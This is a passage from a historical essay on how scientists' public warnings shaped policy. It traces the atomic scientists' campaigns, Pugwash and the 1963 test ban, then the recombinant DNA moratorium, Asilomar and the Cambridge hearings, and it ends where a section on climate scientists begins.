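Boyer goes further than Rabinowitch, arguing that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood were "rooted in the very terror" that the scientists had cultivated. His evidence is the order of events and the testimony of disappointed participants. He also names other causes of the scientists' loss of influence, including Soviet policy and anti-Communist hysteria. Americans might have wanted the hydrogen bomb in 1950 even if no scientist had tried to frighten them, because the Soviet Union had just tested an atomic bomb.

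The public's distrust of the Soviet Union probably determined which remedy people supported out of fear. Scoop's *I Told You So, You Damned Fools* quotes a 1947 survey report from the *Bulletin*, which found that most people thought America could not depend on Russia to be friendly. The report linked this distrust to the wish to keep the bomb secret. People who feared atomic war had a reason to support international control if they trusted Moscow, but a reason to want more bombs if they expected it to cheat. The scientists could increase the fear with their lectures, but they could do little to reduce the distrust.

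Some critics expected fear to have the opposite effect. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, written when the hydrogen bomb was still only planned, reported a complaint that alarmists were helping to frighten the public into "dangerous concessions to Russia". Both predictions were reasonable, since fear makes people want safety but not any particular way of getting it.

Rabinowitch's change of mind also counts against blaming everything on a badly taught public. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1951) quotes a long editorial that he published in that same January issue. He had set international control aside because he thought the West had too few conventional troops, so America had to rely on its atomic weapons. In his view, America would be free to offer to abolish them only when Western armies could stop a Soviet invasion. Rabinowitch was not half-educated about the bomb,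 yet he reached a position close to the public's, at least for the time being.

The newsletter also reported a more alarming use of the warnings. In *One World or None*, the chemist Irving Langmuir had predicted that late in an arms race the best-prepared country would feel almost forced to start a war. Under the heading "Along the Predicted Path", the editors printed his prediction next to a newspaper article by Edmund Walsh, a vice-president at Georgetown University. Walsh argued that the President would be morally justified in using the atomic bomb first if the government were morally certain of an imminent attack, which was the reasoning Langmuir had described as a danger.

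By then the scientists themselves disagreed about the remedy. The same newsletter reviewed a collection of essays on the hydrogen bomb in which Einstein called on nations to renounce violence and create an authority above them, while Urey preferred a union of the Atlantic countries. A military writer in the same book wanted free peoples to have overwhelming force. The reviewer praised the book's account of the bomb's horrors and noted that its proposals conflicted.

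The scientists' two remedies also differed in who could carry them out. Civilian control needed only an act of Congress, which passed one in 1946, although Boyer thinks it created little more than the appearance of civilian control. International control also needed the Soviet government's agreement. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* reports a talk by the historian Lawrence Wittner, who credits public pressure with Truman's decision to explore the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control, but the negotiations broke down. Frightened Americans could write to Congress but had no similar way to press the Soviet government. Their own government, meanwhile, could build a hydrogen bomb without any other country's consent.

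This makes it hard to accept that the scientists could have succeeded by trying harder. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) argues that they helped make the arms race possible by not fully supporting their own campaign. A stronger campaign might have pushed Truman to negotiate for longer, but to succeed it would also have had to change Stalin's mind.

### Fallout and a new warning

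In the Bravo test of March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Radioactive dust fell on nearby islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a 1954 essay reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, quotes the Atomic Energy Commission's announcement that 28 American personnel and 236 islanders had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radiation" during a routine test, and that nobody had burns. It also quotes an eyewitness's letter saying that islanders had arrived with various burns.

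Later tests sent more dust into the upper air, and it came down across the world. It contained strontium 90, a radioactive substance that causes cancer, which scientists found in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. According to *1945–1964 WHO's Right to Health?*, only 17 per cent of Americans knew what fallout was in 1955, and two years later 52 per cent thought it was dangerous. The two figures measure different things, but few people can think something dangerous without having heard of it, so awareness must have grown quickly.

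The philosopher Bertrand Russell responded to the new bombs by organising a joint warning. He met the physicist Joseph Rotblat in April 1954 on a BBC programme about the hydrogen bomb, as Rotblat recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*. Rotblat had worked on the American bomb project and left it in 1944. Russell, Rotblat, Einstein and eight others signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955).

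The Russell–Einstein Manifesto qualified its warning more carefully than the campaigners of 1946 had done, stating that experts considered the worst results possible but not certain. Its remedy was far more ambitious, since it asked mankind to renounce war. The signers would welcome an agreement to give up hydrogen bombs as part of general disarmament, but only as a first step, because both sides would start building the bombs again as soon as war broke out. They did not ask for an end to testing or for any country to disarm alone.

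Two signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto added reservations in its notes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted the renunciation of war limited to war "as a means of settling differences between States". The American geneticist Hermann Muller accepted arms reduction only if it were balanced and covered all weapons. Such notes let a group keep the signatures of people who disagree about the remedy, and let those people record their disagreement before a campaign claims their support. Newspapers seldom print the notes, but a signer can point to them later.

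### Who wanted which remedy

The word "disarmament" covered at least three demands in these years. A test ban would stop countries from testing bombs but would let them keep the ones they had. Negotiated arms control would limit both sides' weapons by treaty, usually with inspection. Unilateral disarmament meant that one country would give up its nuclear weapons whatever the others did.

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), founded in 1958, made the last of these demands of the British government. Its marches to or from Aldermaston, where Britain designed its bombs, drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Russell, CND's first president, resigned in 1960 and helped to lead the Committee of 100, whose members sat down in the streets and waited for the police to arrest them. A court sent him to prison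 for a week in 1961, when he was 89.

| Person or group | Test ban | Negotiated cuts in arms | Unilateral disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto | Not mentioned | Yes, as a first step towards ending war | Not mentioned |
| Linus Pauling | Yes, by international agreement | Yes | Not part of his appeal |
| Hermann Muller | Yes, in the air and sea, once he thought testing a health risk | Yes, if balanced and inspected | No |
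| Joseph Rotblat | Yes | Yes, through private meetings | Helped to found CND, which demanded it of Britain |
| CND and the Committee of 100 | Yes | Yes, as well as British disarmament | Yes, for Britain |

Russell appears in this table twice. In 1955 he signed a manifesto that asked all governments to settle their disputes peacefully, and five years later he was leading illegal sit-downs meant to make one government disarm. The other ten signers had agreed only to the manifesto. A reader who remembered Russell's name from it might easily have thought that the other signers supported the sit-downs too, including Percy Bridgman, who strongly disliked having responsibilities imposed on him.

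### Pauling, Muller and Rotblat

Pauling, Muller and Rotblat all signed the manifesto, and then they took different paths.

Pauling campaigned for roughly the same reasons that climate scientists later gave for campaigning. He held that no dose of radiation was safe. Officials compared fallout with the natural radiation that everyone receives from rocks and space, but Pauling replied that natural radiation also caused cancers and birth defects, so it could not mark a safe level. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. The petition made one clear demand, so newspapers could hardly report it without reporting the remedy.

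Muller had more authority on this subject than Pauling. He had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1946. With a student in Edinburgh, he later found that a given dose produced the same number of mutations in fruit flies whether they received it over a month or in minutes. If that is right, small doses add up. Elof Carlson (2009) explains in *Hermann Joseph Muller* that Muller used this kind of reasoning to conclude that medical X-rays, though low-risk for each patient, caused a predictable number of cancers and mutations when doctors gave them to hundreds of millions of people.

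The science of fallout did not settle the argument about nuclear testing. Suppose, for illustration, that fallout gives each of three billion people an extra one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. It will then kill about 3,000 of them. An official who calls the risk to any one person tiny and a campaigner who says the tests will kill thousands would both be right. To choose between a ban and more tests, people must also decide what the tests are worth.

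Hermann J. Muller wanted the United States to have both atomic and hydrogen bombs, and he supported disarmament only through treaties with inspection. He argued that fallout, except from the largest hydrogen bombs, was too slight to threaten public health. According to Carlson's *About Hermann J. Muller* (2016), he supported American tests to build up an arsenal, but urged a ban on tests in the air and sea when testing by both sides became a health risk. The Nuclear Museum lists him among the signers of a 1958 petition to the United Nations against testing, apparently Pauling's. He therefore came to agree with the campaigners about tests, but not with the many who also opposed the weapons themselves.

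Keeping these questions apart did not protect Muller. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission chose him to speak on the genetic dangers of radiation at a United Nations conference in Geneva, then withdrew his paper. According to Indiana University Libraries' *Hermann J. Muller*, the commission falsely told him that the United Nations had withdrawn it. In fact one of the commissioners, the chemist Willard Libby, distrusted Muller's political past, which included several years in the Soviet Union in the 1930s. The story reached the front page of the *Washington Post* and probably drew more attention to radiation than the paper would have.

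The commission had silenced Muller even though he wanted America to build hydrogen bombs. Carlson writes that some people mistook his concern about radiation for an attack on national defence, while others, who feared any dose, rejected his views because he thought most fallout was too weak to threaten public health. His position took a paragraph to state, but opponents on both sides judged him only by whether he had said that radiation was dangerous.

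Rotblat chose to work through a separate institution. In 1957 he and Russell gathered a small group of scientists in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meeting grew into a lasting organisation. Rabinowitch, who had decided in 1951 that frightening the public did not work, had been planning something similar. Rotblat recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, that by 1955 the two of them had agreed on an agenda for a conference with Soviet scientists. Some scientists avoided any public stand, and Nickerson (2013) notes in *Taking a Stand* that not everyone thought it appropriate to take one.

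An article on Portside names Rotblat as a co-founder of CND, so he did not avoid mass protest himself, but the two organisations had separate roles. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, describes a division of labour that Russell favoured, in which CND took public positions and Pugwash worked mainly in private. A Soviet physicist or a government adviser could therefore attend Pugwash meetings without endorsing a march on Aldermaston, and Pugwash did not have to disavow protesters who acted foolishly.

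The arrangement made Pugwash hard for the public to notice. Times Higher Education's *A disarming chap* described more than 200 quiet conferences that most people had never heard of. Pugwash worked partly because other organisations were campaigning publicly. The engineers could copy it by setting up a technical group that meets the owner and the regulator and takes no part in the campaign. Any engineer who wanted to march would do so under another group's name. But in a small town, people would soon notice that the same engineers belonged to both groups.

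### What brought about the 1963 treaty

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but still allowed them to test underground.

Wittner, who has written a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives protest most of the credit for limits on nuclear weapons. In his Wilson Center talk he called public opinion the critical factor in governments' decisions. Drawing on sources including archives, memoirs and interviews with policymakers, he finds that governments acted more vigorously when the movement was at its strongest. He counts Eisenhower's halt to testing in 1958 and Kennedy's signing of the treaty among the movement's effects. Boyer, though he blames fear for much in the 1940s, agrees that the fear of fallout "played a crucial role" in the pressure for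 a ban.

Two former officials answered Wittner at the same event. David Patterson, who had edited the State Department's published records, said that most leaders were fairly pragmatic and that the movement was only one of several influences on them. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, said that he and his colleagues had responded to the movement daily, but that officials also worked to change public opinion. In the 1980s, he said, the Reagan administration proposed abolishing a whole class of missiles because it expected Moscow to refuse and hoped to win over the public. If officials can shape opinion, a government that acts when opinion is strong may be responding to views it helped create.

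Even Wittner, at the end of his book on the 1950s and 1960s, calls the result an "ambiguous victory". In a review titled *Resisting The Bomb*, Pearson (1999) asks whether the victory belonged to the movement or to the statesmen. Pearson accepts that people would have worried less without the movement, but says their worries did not push the great powers into real disarmament.

Norman Cousins's career makes it even harder to separate protest from diplomacy. Cousins edited an American magazine and founded SANE, a group that campaigned against nuclear testing. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, calls his role in the treaty critical. According to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, Cousins offered in November 1962 to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on Kennedy's behalf. He then travelled between the two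 men, eased Khrushchev's suspicions and helped write the June 1963 speech that opened the way to talks. Kennedy knew Cousins as the leader of a protest movement, but Cousins contributed to the treaty through private diplomacy. Rotblat likewise believed that the quiet meetings at Pugwash had helped.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened both leaders, and it is a strong rival explanation for the treaty's timing. Protest had been loud for years by then, yet the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 after a pause of nearly three years.

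The treaty's terms show how far the protesters' influence reached. Governments gave up the tests that spread fallout but kept testing underground, which met the public's most immediate fear without reducing any arsenal. They also exempted underground tests for a practical reason. They could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but they could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and Washington and Moscow disagreed about inspections.

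Many people thought the 1963 test ban treaty was the beginning of the end of the arms race. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes euphoria in the press and a general belief that further agreements would follow. But the stockpiles kept growing, and protest declined sharply from the mid-1960s. Some activists were exhausted, others turned to the Vietnam War, and many thought the danger had passed. Some people had hoped that public anger about fallout would grow into support for disarmament, but the anger ended once the fallout stopped.

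### Which remedies a warning favours

The physicists proposed their remedy in 1945 and repeated it for years, but that was not enough to secure it. The kind of danger also matters, because some dangers allow more remedies than others. Somebody who fears a Soviet attack can reasonably hope that more American bombs will prevent one. The campaign against atmospheric testing had an easier task, because the obvious rival remedy, more tests, would have put more strontium 90 in milk.

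When people are drawn to a rival remedy, warners can explain why they think it will fail. In 1945, Franck and colleagues argued that a larger stockpile would not make America safe from surprise attack, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be more tempted to strike first. Rabinowitch's complaint about a half-educated public suggests that the public campaign's emphasis on ruined cities overshadowed this kind of argument. The engineers might spend less of their statement on the flood and more on why demolition would leave the town without water.

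But the public may have been right to prefer the second choice. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Believers in deterrence, the theory that a country can prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate, credit the weapons, while others credit luck. Either way, understanding a bomb gives scientists no special authority on whether Moscow will keep a treaty, and people who accept their physics but reject their diplomatic advice have not necessarily misunderstood them.

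Opinion surveys from around 1950 could test Boyer's claim that fear fed support for the hydrogen bomb, if they asked the same people how much they feared atomic war, how far they trusted the Soviet Union and whether they wanted the new bomb. If Boyer is right, frightened people should have supported the bomb more often than calmer people who distrusted Moscow just as much. Even then, people might have become frightened because they already saw Moscow as an enemy, so historians would also want to compare towns where the atomic scientists lectured with similar towns where they did not.

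The best evidence on whether protest was decisive in producing the 1963 test ban treaty would be records of the reasons Kennedy and Khrushchev gave in private, especially Khrushchev, who did not face competitive elections. Another test is to compare countries, since France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years after 1963. If protest was decisive, the French movement should have been much weaker than the British and American ones when France refused to sign.

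## Whether the alarm itself was a mistake: recombinant DNA and Asilomar

The atomic scientists were right about the bomb. But in the 1970s, a group of molecular biologists warned of a danger from recombinant DNA that has never appeared, and some of them later regretted the warning. It may have been a mistake, or it may have been justified and they were lucky that no harm came.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers in California found that a certain enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that any two pieces cut this way will join. They could attach a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put it into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene every time it divided. Some scientists feared this might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. If *E. coli* carrying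 genes from a tumour virus escaped on a technician's hands, it might settle in people's intestines and spread.

The worry began with an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. He wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. In June 1971, his student Janet Mertz mentioned at a summer course that the group might also put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher who taught there, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg was indignant but consulted colleagues and put off that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

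### Two letters and a pause

In June 1973, at a conference in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described how easily a new enzyme joined DNA from different sources. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. Participants still there on the last morning voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. Singer and Söll wrote in it that scientists might soon create hybrid viruses and plasmids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They added that the work might also improve human health, and asked the Academy to set up a committee. At least one newspaper, The Spectator (1973), also conveyed the uncertainty, reporting that Ed Ziff, one of the two younger researchers, called the risks hypothetical.

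The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists who had written asking for plasmids planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

That July, eleven scientists signed what is now called the Berg letter. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. They also asked the NIH to write safety rules and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The moratorium was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Many biologists protested, but everyone observed it, according to the National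 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Unlike the engineers in the dam case, Berg and his colleagues supplied a remedy with their warning. It applied to their own work and had a stated end. But the signers did not all have the same reasons for signing. Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist, learned that Berg's committee included nobody from his field. By one journalist's account, which Fredrickson summarises, he feared that the committee would restrict only his research, and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign.

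### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting was held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, some 90 of them American, and Berg chose the final list. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the end. Grace (2015) notes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the programme. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own, and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

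They discussed containment instead. Air filters, sealed cabinets and careful habits can keep a microbe inside a laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged them to weaken the microbe too, so that it would die outside the laboratory. The organisers combined the two methods in a scheme with four levels of risk, from minimal to high, and matched each level to a type of laboratory and a type of microbe. They asked scientists not to attempt a few of the most dangerous experiments.

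On the third evening, a panel of lawyers alarmed the scientists. Alexander Capron told them that weighing risks against benefits was a social decision and that they were not competent to make it. Roger Dworkin described the lawsuits that would follow an accident. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then united so that the world would see them finish what they had begun. The organisers stayed up most of the night drafting a statement, and the next morning four or five people voted against it. They included James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Cohen, who protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording.

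The next day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules. On 23 June 1976, the NIH issued full guidelines, which bound every laboratory it funded. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) explains that this was possible because the scientists had made a promise, which a government agency can turn into a rule much more easily than an appeal to other people. It calls the promise a "commissive", a term from the philosophy of language for a statement that commits the speaker to do something.

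### What Cambridge and Congress made of it

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research at P3, the second strictest of the NIH's four grades of physical containment. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, found out. In February 1976, Harvard placed a notice in a local newspaper's classified pages announcing that it would "renovate" some space, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard, who asked whether visitors to the building might catch something. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to a Harvard meeting, and in June a Boston weekly ran a cover story that reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

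Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to make a car park. He suggested in the press that the scientists might build a monster and asked whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". At the hearings, though, he asked sensible questions. He wanted to know why anyone would put a P3 laboratory in one of the most crowded cities in the country instead of a P4 laboratory somewhere empty. He also asked what the scientists would pour into the sewers, which overflowed into the river where he had fished as a boy.

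The council halted the work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), the board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, and George Wald, another Nobel laureate, who opposed the research. In January 1977, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH's rules with some extra conditions. The city forbade only work that needed P4 containment. The board thus reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, who had not thought to invite such citizens.

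Elsewhere, people attached other fears and demands to the warning.

| Who | What worried them | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Signers of the Berg letter | Microbes with new toxins, drug resistance or tumour genes | A short halt to two kinds of experiment, then safety rules |
| Science for the People | Scientists judging the risks of their own work | A longer halt, until the public had a say |
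| Alfred Vellucci | Germs escaping into a crowded city | A local halt and a decision by residents |
| Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | The genetic engineering of people | A debate on whether to do the research at all |
| Jeremy Rifkin, an activist | Genetic engineering in general | Bans and, later, court orders |

Rifkin's supporters disrupted a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977 by chanting "We shall not be cloned", and a lawyer for the biotechnology company Genentech remembered marchers in Berkeley using the same slogan. In 1983, Rifkin sued the NIH for approving an outdoor trial of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A federal judge stopped the trial the next year because the agency had not properly examined its environmental effects. Rifkin could sue because the NIH guidelines that grew out of Asilomar required the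 agency to approve such trials, which gave him an official decision to challenge.

In Congress, Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for breaking the NIH's rules. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978, members had introduced sixteen bills, none of which became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, Kennedy withdrew his support for his own, and the feared accidents did not happen.

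These campaigners used hearings, lawsuits, banners and legislation, so the scientists who had raised the alarm never had to decide whether to condemn a crime. They did have to reject some interpretations of their warnings. When a California legislator implied that Berg supported a bill to permanently impose rules at least as strict as the NIH's, Berg replied that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent. He also toured city councils and universities to argue against local bans, and Singer testified in Cambridge. In a letter about the NIH guidelines, Singer called them "quite stringent" and reminded her correspondent that she had been among the first to call attention to the hazards, which few defenders of the research could say.

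But the warners could not dismiss their opponents as ignorant of the science, because Wald, Hubbard and Signer were all biologists. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had attended Asilomar, thought the guidelines inadequate. Singer and Berg criticised him for holding this view while doing what they considered recombinant DNA experiments in his own laboratory, according to a National Library of Medicine note on the correspondence.

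### Watson's scorn and Berg's doubt

Watson changed his mind first. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable if the work led to control of cancer. Watson answered that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have had nothing to do with the experiments. He signed the Berg letter the following year. Seven months later, at Asilomar, he demanded an end to the moratorium, and Singer stood up to ask what had changed. He later called himself a "jackass" for signing, and described the moratorium as "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of".

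Watson complained at Asilomar that nobody could measure the risks, but that had been just as true when he signed the letter calling for a moratorium. Berg had concluded from the same ignorance that scientists should wait. Not knowing the risks isn't enough to settle whether to wait, because the choice also depends on how bad the worst plausible outcome is and how much would be lost by waiting. In 1977, Watson also compared the affair with the rush to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came, but the absence of a war doesn't show that building them was foolish.

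Berg was less certain. In March 1977, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him on television whether he regretted speaking out. "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," Berg said, but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. He could consistently defend the decision on the evidence he had in 1974 and still doubt he would repeat it, because his doubt also reflected the years of hearings that followed. He had not foreseen them, and he described them to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous".

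Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments and that nobody had documented any hazard to public health. They granted that the people who had seen no risk were right. They still thought the warning had served science well, because the public debate produced support for a measured approach, Congress passed no restrictive law, and officials accepted rules that they could loosen as knowledge grew. Both were judging their own conduct, and Berg had by then won a Nobel Prize for the research, so their approval of the warning is weaker evidence than their admission about the risk.

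### A false alarm or a reasonable precaution

People use "false alarm" for two different things. One is shouting "fire" without having seen or smelled anything. The other is smelling gas, clearing the building and then learning that the smell came from a drain. The building was safe in both cases, but the second person did nothing wrong, given what they knew at the time.

When a warning concerns a small chance of great harm, the harm usually won't happen, even if the warning is correct. If engineers correctly warned that each of fifty dams had a one-in-fifty chance of failing, they should expect about forty-nine to stand. Grace similarly argues that the biologists could justify caution without thinking a disaster more likely than not. They had written that some hybrids "may" prove hazardous. Fredrickson wants people judging Asilomar to ignore both the absence of accidents and the many discoveries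 that followed.

Given what the biologists knew in 1974, they had good reason to speak out. They could describe how a harmful microbe might arise, but nobody had tested whether it would. Boyer and Cohen had made recombining DNA so easy that, in Berg's words, "anybody" could "do anything", and many of the newcomers had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson remembers laboratories where people sucked viruses by mouth into glass tubes plugged with cotton.

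Some reassuring evidence was already available. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and records showed no change in cancer rates. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, and a colleague brought experimental results to Asilomar suggesting that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Anderson thought the meeting had a "certain comic atmosphere" because so few participants had ever worked with dangerous germs. When he asked the members of one panel whether they had, they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience.

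This is the strongest evidence that the warners were careless. They were biochemists and geneticists worried about epidemics, and they could have consulted people who studied epidemics before publishing. Lefevere and Schliesser's criticism of closed scientific communities applies to them, although here the neglected outsiders would have calmed them down. But Anderson brought his evidence to a meeting that the Berg letter had called for, and he voted for the final statement because he had not had time to consider everything and felt he could not be completely negative. Grace finds no argument for safety so strong that the scientists should obviously have seen it in advance, and reports that scientists still disagree about this.

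The 1974 warning was therefore reasonable but proved unneeded. The strictness of the rules is harder to defend. Scientists met again in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and largely dismissed the idea that the laboratory strain could become a dangerous germ, but the NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978.

In February 1978, Berg drafted a new letter saying that the danger now looked much smaller, and cited more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each study had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm, 250 of them would still have passed without incident about 78 per cent of the time (0.999^250). The biology was better evidence of safety. Berg never published the letter because the political pressure had already eased, so the scientists who had published their warning in three journals did not announce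 in the same way that the danger now looked smaller.

### What the warning cost and what it bought

The pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, but its consequences lasted longer. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or farther away until their own laboratory was ready. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city prohibited experiments the NIH allowed, writing, "We need to be cloning now." Berg hardly had time for research.

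Delay can also lead to deaths if it holds up medicines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless work had one chance in a thousand of starting an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, and that the pause and the rules halved this chance, saving 50 lives on average. If drugs made with the technique would one day save 10,000 lives a year, delaying them all by two days would lose more lives than the precautions saved. If the epidemic would have killed ten million, the precautions saved 5,000 lives on average, enough to justify a delay of six months. Watson's impatience and Berg's caution could each have been right, depending on how many people an epidemic would have killed, which neither man knew.

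The pause probably delayed medicines by much less time than it lasted. Berg and Singer recall that useful products came later than scientists had predicted because the experiments turned out to be harder than expected.

The precautions might not have halved the risk, either. The weakened bacteria that scientists bred after Asilomar survived better than their makers believed. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape once a month and that better procedures halve the number of escapes. The procedures would halve the number of stomach aches if that were all the organisms caused, but if one escape could wreck civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month.

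The clearest gain was that the rules could change. The scientists had asked for regular review, and the NIH could loosen its guidelines without a vote in Congress. By 1980, it had moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and in 1981 it made the guidelines voluntary. If the California bill that claimed Berg's support had become law, it would have made the 1976 precautions a permanent minimum. Fear of such laws also motivated the scientists. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, his report on the fiftieth anniversary meeting, that they adopted rules because they expected the government's to be harsher.

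People disagree about whether the warning also won public trust. Berg believed that scientists earned it by raising the danger themselves, and Baltimore said for the 2025 anniversary that things would have been "a lot worse" otherwise. Hurlbut (2025) argued in *Taking responsibility* that scientific self-regulation may win acquiescence for a while but "ultimately it has engendered reactive distrust". Luck also protected the scientists' reputation. A few weeks before Asilomar, Berg learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California had secretly applied for a patent on the main technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the whole effort would have looked like a way of getting rich.

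Scheffler's history of the Boston area has evidence for both sides. In 1981, a company called the Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. One founder offered to swallow anything the company made. About 200 residents came to a meeting, where an alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. The company gave up the site. But Biogen chose Cambridge over neighbouring towns, despite its stricter rules, because "the battle has been fought" there, as an executive put it. Nobody came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982. Even Vellucci had changed his mind, mainly because of the taxes and jobs.

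In Cambridge, suspicion faded after residents had questioned the scientists, written rules and started to receive some of the money. In Somerville, people knew only that scientists had once been afraid, and the Berg letter made them more suspicious. Candour alone did not earn the scientists trust where no local process followed it.

### The questions left off the programme

Critics often say that the backlash came because the scientists discussed only safety. Some people had wanted to discuss more than safety from the start. At a course in Sicily in the summer of 1971, where Berg described his plans, students argued about ethics until midnight, though Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards, according to an account quoted in Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). Mertz herself feared that the work might lead to eugenics. *Shifting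 Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, shows that many people assumed recombinant DNA was about redesigning humans. In 1975, *The New York Times* wrote of "armies of obedient slaves".

Berg and Singer reply that they left these subjects out on purpose, because they had only a few days and human genetic engineering was far off, while a laboratory accident could have happened that week.

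The Cambridge hearings suggest that Asilomar's choice of participants did more harm than its narrow choice of topics. Vellucci asked about population density and sewage, and residents later asked about leaking wooden pipes. These questions concerned containment, which was Asilomar's subject. The review board declared the philosophical issues beyond its remit, much as Berg had done. People in Cambridge were angry that others had settled the safety question without them, and that Harvard had announced its laboratory in terms few readers could have understood. The choice of participants also distorted the discussion, because the people judging the risk wanted to do the experiments. Fifty years later, Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that most participants were "worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

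The narrow agenda had one serious gap in leaving out biological weapons. The organisers considered the matter settled because a treaty banning them was about to take effect. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme that rules for American laboratories would not have stopped, and Cobb writes that the Soviet scientists at Asilomar were involved in it.

A broader agenda also has drawbacks. In February 2025, 300 people, including campaigners, artists and members of Indigenous groups, met at Asilomar to discuss weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of altered organisms and the public's role in these areas. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing the support of only a tenth of the participants. Making Science Public describes these as requests for other people to act, which do not bind the people who signed them. Despite its breadth, the meeting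 held no debate on human genetic engineering.

In 1975, the organisers could have kept the programme narrow but invited a wider range of people. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, later suggested that they could have asked health and environmental organisations for nominations and invited papers from anyone, though he admitted that they might then have lost control of the discussion. A few specialists in epidemics, a laboratory technician and a public health officer from a university town would have raised Anderson's and Vellucci's objections before the vote. The Academy could have named another body to take up human genetic engineering, so that people worried about it could raise their concerns somewhere other than a hearing about a building at Harvard.

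## Whether corrections reach a movement: climate scientists and civil disobedience

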